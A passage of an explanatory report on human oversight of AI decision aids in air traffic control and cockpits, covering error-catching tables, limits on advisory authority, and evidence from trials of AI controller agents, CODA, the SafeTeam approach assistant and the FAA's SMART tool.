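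The researchers worked with two simplified, open-source versions of the system. For every entry in the tables, they compared the network's answer with the correct one and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system would look in this smaller table first and use the network only if it found nothing there. In the best designs, the network handled at least 97% of the entries, and the combination was more than ten times smaller than the original table for vertical advisories and almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal ones. (They call this combination a "Safety Net," though it is not a safety net in the usual air traffic sense.)

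This is strong protection, because pilots never have to detect the network's known errors. But it covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft also fly between them. The full system's tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones tested. More importantly, the method works only if someone has already defined the right answer for every situation. ACAS X has such a definition, but a conflict aid for a whole sector does not. If each of 15 aircraft had only ten possible positions, ten levels and ten speeds, there would be 10⁴⁵ combinations to check.

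A provider could instead have a conventional program check each recommendation for new conflicts before the controller sees it. This would catch some bad advice, but not the advice in the example, because the conventional program would probably assume a normal climb too. To catch that error, the two programs would need different information as well as different methods.

Limiting the aid's authority may be simpler. In the example, the provider could prevent the aid from recommending a climb with less than five minutes left before the conflict. After a minute to check the advice and start the climb, even the slow aircraft would have four minutes, just enough to gain 1,000 feet. The limit works even if no one thought of landing gear when setting it. However, controllers would get no help with conflicts that appear late, so they would have to stay good at solving them.

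### Explanations and deliberate errors

An explanation helps only if the controller can use it before the decision is due. "Climb to 19,000 feet because this resembles 4,000 earlier conflicts" takes seconds to read but gives the controller nothing to check. "Assumes a climb of 1,500 feet per minute" would be better. A controller who knows the aircraft is struggling to climb can see at once that the advice is wrong, and one who doesn't can compare the assumed rate with the radar label after a few seconds of climb. The developer may find it hard to extract such an assumption from a learned model, and it must be the one the model actually depends on. Otherwise, the explanation will make bad advice more persuasive.

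The sponsor also has to test whether controllers reject bad advice, by including some in a simulation. The bad advice should be rare and taken from mistakes the aid made in development, since an absurd recommendation invented for the trial would be too easy to spot. The sponsor should also check how controllers respond to good advice, because an explanation that halves acceptance of bad advice is much less valuable if it also makes controllers distrust good advice.

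The person using the aid cannot see some problems. Suppose that after an update the aid's error rate doubles from one in 500 recommendations to one in 250. A controller who sees 60 recommendations a shift would see one error about every four shifts instead of every eight, and could easily miss the change. A provider that reviews 10,000 recommendations a week would see about 40 errors instead of 20. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a second layer of oversight, in which developers and others review performance over many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. This layer deals with drift and bad updates better than asking controllers to be vigilant, but it works too slowly to help a controller with the conflict currently on the screen.

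Kirwan turned considerations like these into 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The set goes further than a regulator's would, because it includes staff competence and well-being, which can affect people's ability to detect the system's errors. He argues that aviation should not wait to learn such requirements from experience, since electronic cockpit displays initially brought a spate of accidents involving automation. He applied the set to three early prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower, and their design teams found the approach acceptable. This shows that designers can use the requirements, but not yet that the resulting systems are safer.

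In their work for HUCAN, Lanzi and colleagues point out that fault trees and similar techniques trace the effects of component failures, but are poorly suited to analyzing human performance or systems whose parts influence one another over time. In the example, no component failed, so a fault tree might contain no branch for the accident. Lanzi and colleagues conclude that safety "is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system," because it depends on the people, procedures and other equipment around it. If they are right, certifying the aid is not enough to show that it is safe, and each provider has to test it with its own controllers and traffic.

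### The case for bounded advice

Supporters of advisory tools can fairly reply that many of them meet all three conditions. For example, an aid might recommend a landing order half an hour ahead. The controller has time to check the order, can see the arrivals on a separate display, and can keep the existing order if the advice looks wrong. A poor order would usually cause delay, and controllers would still separate the aircraft as normal. It is reasonable to say that a person makes this decision, and a sponsor could support that claim with a fairly modest trial.

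The reply is weaker in an emergency, when the same aid has the same authority but the controller has less time. Larwood and colleagues use the example of a runway-scheduling aid, prompted by a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and the controller, who was handling a complex situation with a high workload, missed an opportunity to land it earlier. A good recommendation could have helped, but the researchers expect that a controller that busy would either ignore it or follow it without having time to understand it.

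A provider can allow for this by specifying when the aid may give advice and testing the emergency separately. The provider also has to keep traffic within what controllers can manage without the aid, or their right to reject its advice will be of little use.

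## What have tests of AI tools in aviation shown?

Trials that deliberately make an AI tool fail or give wrong advice are still rare, and none of the results below comes from one. The four cases are an exam for AI agents that control simulated traffic, a system that shares flights between a controller and an AI, a cockpit warning about poor approaches, and a planning tool already in use across the United States.

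### An exam for AI agents

NATS, the UK's en-route air traffic control provider, starts new controllers on a five-month basic course. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, talking by radio to people who play the pilots, while instructors grade them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for AI agents by rebuilding the exercises in a computer model of the airspace and letting the agents control the traffic.

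The agents in this study, Hawk and Falcon, are programs that give clearances themselves. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans to find a safe and efficient combination. Neither learned its behaviour from examples, so the results provide little evidence about weaknesses specific to machine learning, but the same exam could be used to test a learned agent.

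The final test is three half-hour exercises that NATS does not show trainees or agents beforehand. An instructor watches each exercise, writes a report and grades the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, though a pattern of errors may.

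The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk improved because its developers acted on the assessor's comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. If both assessments used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

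The grades seem reasonably sound. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked the runs identically. The agreement is moderate but well above chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. Two instructors could still easily disagree about a single run, which is a good reason to have an assessor.

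Both agents failed on safety even though the assessor's comments recorded no loss of separation. NATS teaches trainees to give clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another instruction. For example, a climbing aircraft levels off 1,000 feet below the one it has to cross and stays there until they have passed. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation this way, and one unsafe clearance.

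This standard matters to anyone who has to take over. If every clearance is safe without a follow-up, the agent can stop at any moment and the new controller has time to understand the traffic. Otherwise, the controller may take over two aircraft that will stay separated only if they receive an instruction the agent had not yet given. During the 2025 outages, aircraft around Newark depended on clearances that were safe without a follow-up.

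### Why a pass would not show that a person can take over

The humans "in the loop" in this study were the instructors and the assessor, who judged the agents. Nobody had to supervise an agent, notice its mistakes or take over its traffic. Even if Hawk had passed everything, the exam would have shown only how well Hawk controls aircraft, not how well a person could take over, which depends on what that person knows when Hawk stops. By Bainbridge's argument, a better agent could make the takeover harder.

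The exam also covers less than a controller's job. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors, so the agents send instructions electronically and don't have to understand pilots' speech. None of the objectives they included mentions an emergency or an equipment failure. A trainee who passes the basic course still needs further training to get a licence. But a trainee's pass is also evidence of skills the exam doesn't measure, because a person who can manage Medway can probably also tell when a pilot sounds confused, while software with the same grades may not be able to.

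Researchers could use the same platform to test takeovers by stopping an agent halfway through an exercise and having a licensed controller who has been watching finish it. For comparison, other controllers would take over the same exercise from a human colleague. Falcon might do worse than Hawk in this test, because a controller would probably find it harder to work out what its half-finished plans were meant to achieve. Carvell and colleagues found Falcon's solutions less like the techniques that NATS teaches, because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

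### Sharing flights with an AI

SESAR's CODA project, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, did have controllers work alongside an AI. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, describes a system that tries to anticipate when a controller will need help and proposes flights for an AI to handle. It works in a loop:

1. The system predicts the traffic and the tasks it will create for the controller.
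2. It estimates the controller's current workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance from brain activity, which electrodes on the scalp record (electroencephalography, or EEG).
3. It predicts how these four states will change.
4. If it foresees a problem, such as a peak in workload, it proposes giving some flights to the AI. A suitable flight might be one that crosses the sector without coming near other traffic.
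5. The new division of work affects the controller, and the system estimates the controller's state again.

The system has two settings. In the low setting, the controller has to approve each proposal. In the high setting, the system assigns flights to the AI automatically and the controller can take them back. If the controller is too busy to respond in the high setting, the system's choice stands by default, as with EASA's Level 2B.

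Four controllers tested CODA in Madrid in March 2025, in a simulation with realistic traffic and people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell steadily in another and peaked twice in the third. Bonelli reports that vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts during the peaks.

Controllers' workload did not change significantly, although one of the system's main purposes is to prevent workload peaks. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time controllers needed to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the AI's aircraft. Practice should solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. A controller who gives four of 12 flights to the AI and keeps checking them still has 12 flights to watch. If the controller stops checking, workload falls, but the controller may have to take those four flights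 back at short notice without an up-to-date picture of them.

The trial showed no measurable increase in the traffic the sector could handle, but Bonelli expects CODA to make an increase possible. A provider that used CODA to handle more traffic would have to test what happens when the AI fails at the higher traffic level.

### If the state estimate is wrong

According to Bonelli, EEG reliably measured a controller's current workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, but predictions of these states were less successful. Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. The poor vigilance predictions are a particular concern because controllers tend to lose vigilance on quiet shifts, when nothing in the traffic suggests a problem.

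A fairly accurate estimate of overload can still lead to a lot of unnecessary help. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 50 of every 1,000 ten-minute periods, and the system detects 90% of these but also reports overload in 10% of the periods when the controller is coping. It will offer help 140 times, 95 of them when the controller doesn't need it. About two in three of its interventions would therefore take flights away from a controller who was coping, and who would then know less about those flights. In the five overloaded periods that the system misses, a controller who has come to expect its help may be slow to ask a colleague.

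The system could also detect a problem and respond in the wrong way. An overloaded controller needs less work, but a drowsy one may need more work or a break. If the system responded to fatigue at four in the morning by giving flights to the AI, it would add to the underload that the FAA's fatigue panel warned about. In the low setting, the controller can reject the proposal, but a very tired or busy controller is not in a good position to assess it.

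Some of the favourable results depend on the same kind of estimate. The project assessed teamwork with an index that combines brain measurements, questionnaires and system logs. If the EEG estimate of a controller's stress were wrong, the system could act on the error and the evaluation could then record the result as an improvement. The drop in conflicts during traffic peaks is better evidence because it does not depend on estimating anyone's mental state, though it comes from only four controllers.

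Bonelli reports that CODA maintained safety "in normal conditions" and describes no scenario with a failure. Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of a wrong estimate of the controller's state. They could feed the system a recording from a rested controller while the participant works through a traffic peak, and see whether the participant asks for help or gives flights to the AI without prompting. They could also stop the AI while it is managing several flights and measure how long the controller takes to deal with all of them.

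### A warning about unstable approaches

By the time an airliner is 1,000 feet above the airfield, it should be on the correct path at the right speed, with its landing gear and flaps set and without descending too fast. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and the crew should abandon the landing and go around for another attempt. A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach or landing from 1984 to 1997 and found that unstable approaches helped cause about two-thirds of them.

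The European SafeTeam project built an assistant that uses machine learning to predict an unstable approach when the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway. If it predicts one, a yellow "STABILIZE" message appears on the pilot's main display, and the pilot decides whether to correct the approach or go around. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the assistant with five pilots from three airlines in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Each pilot was meant to fly three approaches with the assistant's display and three without it. Some approaches included a tailwind, a shortcut or an instruction to keep the speed up. The prediction model ran on every approach, even when the pilot could not see its output.

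The researchers analysed 24 approaches, of which eight were unstable. The model predicted instability twice and was right once, so it identified one of the eight unstable approaches. In its original tests, it had identified 53% of unstable approaches. Eight is a small sample, but the model had probably become worse, because at a 53% detection rate it would have identified one or none of the eight only about 2% of the time.

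The likely reason is that the simulator data differed from the model's training data. Its developers had trained it on flights by the Airbus A320 family, and the simulator represented a Dornier 728, which is lighter and flies its approaches more slowly. When the researchers had the simulated aircraft follow the paths of 88 real unstable approaches, the model detected only 21. They could not tell whether the cause was the aircraft, the airport or the airline. They then added 8 knots to the airspeed that the model received and adjusted its warning threshold, but it still missed most of the unstable approaches in the trial. No component had failed, and nothing on the display showed the pilots that the assistant was missing most unstable approaches.

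The pilots went around on only one of the eight unstable approaches, the one the model had detected. That pilot was already considering a go-around and said the message helped confirm the decision. The report's summary presents the trial as support for the assistant's benefits, especially in getting pilots to go around when they should, but its later discussion states that the data do not allow firm conclusions about this effect.

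The pilots also rated their situation awareness higher with the assistant, at 9.6 out of 11 compared with 8.2 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to attribute to the assistant's messages, because there were no more than two in the whole trial. The pilots may have taken the absence of a message as reassurance, which would be dangerous with a model that misses seven unstable approaches in eight. They also knew that the researchers were testing the assistant and which runs included it.

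The message also came late. On a standard descent path, an aircraft reaches 1,000 feet about 3.1 miles from the runway, which at 150 knots is about 20 seconds after it passes the 4-mile point. One pilot said it would take an extra three seconds to work out whether the message referred to speed, height or something else. The same pilot worried that a false alert could send someone looking for a problem that does not exist while a real one develops. Participants suggested giving the warning at 6 miles, which would allow nearly 70 seconds, and naming the parameter that needs attention. But an earlier prediction might be less accurate, because more can change before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet.

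Beller and colleagues did not plan any false or missing messages. The few that occurred are useful, but not enough to show how pilots respond to them. A follow-up trial could suppress the message on approaches that are about to become unstable, then compare how often pilots go around with the silent assistant and with no assistant. If they go around less often with the silent assistant, they are relying on it too much.

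### The FAA's planning tool

The fourth tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is already in service. It forecasts congestion and recommends changes to routes and departure times, using about 200 data streams that include weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The FAA began limited use on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that SMART now covers all 22 en-route centres.

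SMART advises traffic managers, who balance demand across the airspace. It does not separate aircraft, which remains the controllers' job. Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, said in an interview in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" because a traffic manager chooses whether to accept each recommendation. The FAA says its staff review all the recommendations and local facilities can decline them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

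The claim that humans decide is plausible for ordinary planning. A traffic manager often has hours to consider a new route, can check it against the FAA's existing systems, and can keep the original plan. To show that this review works, the FAA would need to report how many recommendations people reject and how many bad ones they accept.

The published results concern savings in time and fuel. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* gives the FAA's figures for the initial deployment around Washington. On average, each flight rerouted with SMART's help saved 10 minutes and used almost 80 gallons less fuel, but there were only about 180 of them. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days before the national expansion. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. In Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to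 cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, the FAA cites a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, but this flight is clearly not typical.

A traffic manager approves the route SMART recommends, but a controller handles the aircraft when it arrives. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union, NATCA, said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not say how the tool would affect controllers. A human performance argument for SMART would have to cover both traffic managers and controllers.

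House Democrats made similar criticisms in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and had heard that frontline staff learned of the launch a few days beforehand or not at all. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes one of the airports, called for controller feedback and independently verified testing, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that on 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, performance standards and training.

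Officials say phased testing, employee training and assessments came before SMART's national expansion. But 24 House Democrats wrote in a letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, that the FAA had planned 90 days of validation and expanded the tool after 50. At a hearing on 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford said validation with airlines was still under way. When a member asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer working on the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmarks.

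None of these letters and news reports identifies a published FAA safety assessment of SMART, though the agency may have an internal one. If it followed its own safety manual, it should also have measurable targets for checking the risks it predicted, and Bedford could have cited them. The critics who signed the letters all belong to the party opposed to the administration, but any sponsor of new automation has to answer the question they raise.

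### Delay and lost separation

Bad advice from SMART would usually cause delay. A flight might take a longer route or wait at the gate unnecessarily, which costs money but does not bring aircraft too close together. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety. The FAA has a convincing argument that a single bad reroute would do limited harm, because controllers still separate the aircraft with their own equipment.

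The argument is weaker when one error affects many flights. Suppose a sector's controllers can manage 15 aircraft in good weather. SMART predicts that a storm will stay away from the sector, so a traffic manager accepts a plan that will bring the total to 15. The storm moves in faster than expected, crews ask to fly around it, and the controllers can now manage only ten. If the traffic manager notices while five of the flights are still on the ground, those flights are delayed. If all 15 are already in the air, the controllers have too much traffic and are more likely to miss a conflict. SMART would have contributed to any resulting loss of separation, even though it gave no instructions to aircraft.

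Bedford told the hearing about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert. He argued that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. He may be right, but SMART's forecasts will sometimes be wrong too, and a record of minutes saved will not show the effect on controllers. The FAA could also record how often a sector receives more traffic than planned after a reroute, and how much warning its controllers get.

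Losing SMART should be less urgent than losing a conflict tool, because SMART works alongside the existing systems and much of its advice concerns flights that have not departed. But it runs in the cloud and needs data connections. A failure like the Northeast fibre outage, which happened on the day SMART launched, might leave some traffic managers without the tool just when they have hundreds of flights to reroute. Traffic managers who have used it for years may also be out of practice at planning without it.

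The table compares the evidence from the four cases:

| Case | Normal operation | Abnormal conditions | Degraded operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents (Carvell and colleagues) | Hawk met the trainee standard in three of four competencies, but not in safety | No objective in the exam mentions emergencies | No evidence about takeover, because nobody worked with the agents |
| CODA (Bonelli) | With four controllers, stress fell and workload did not change significantly | Fewer conflicts during traffic peaks, but no reported emergencies or severe weather | No reported test of a wrong state estimate or a failed AI |
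| SafeTeam assistant (Beller and colleagues) | Pilots rated their awareness higher, but the model caught only one of eight unstable approaches | Tailwinds and shortcuts, which are demanding but fairly routine | One false alert and seven misses, all unplanned and too few to show how pilots respond |
| SMART (FAA figures and statements) | Reported savings on about 180 flights, with no figures on rejected or bad advice | Bedford's account of a storm in which SMART might have helped, but no trial results | No published results |
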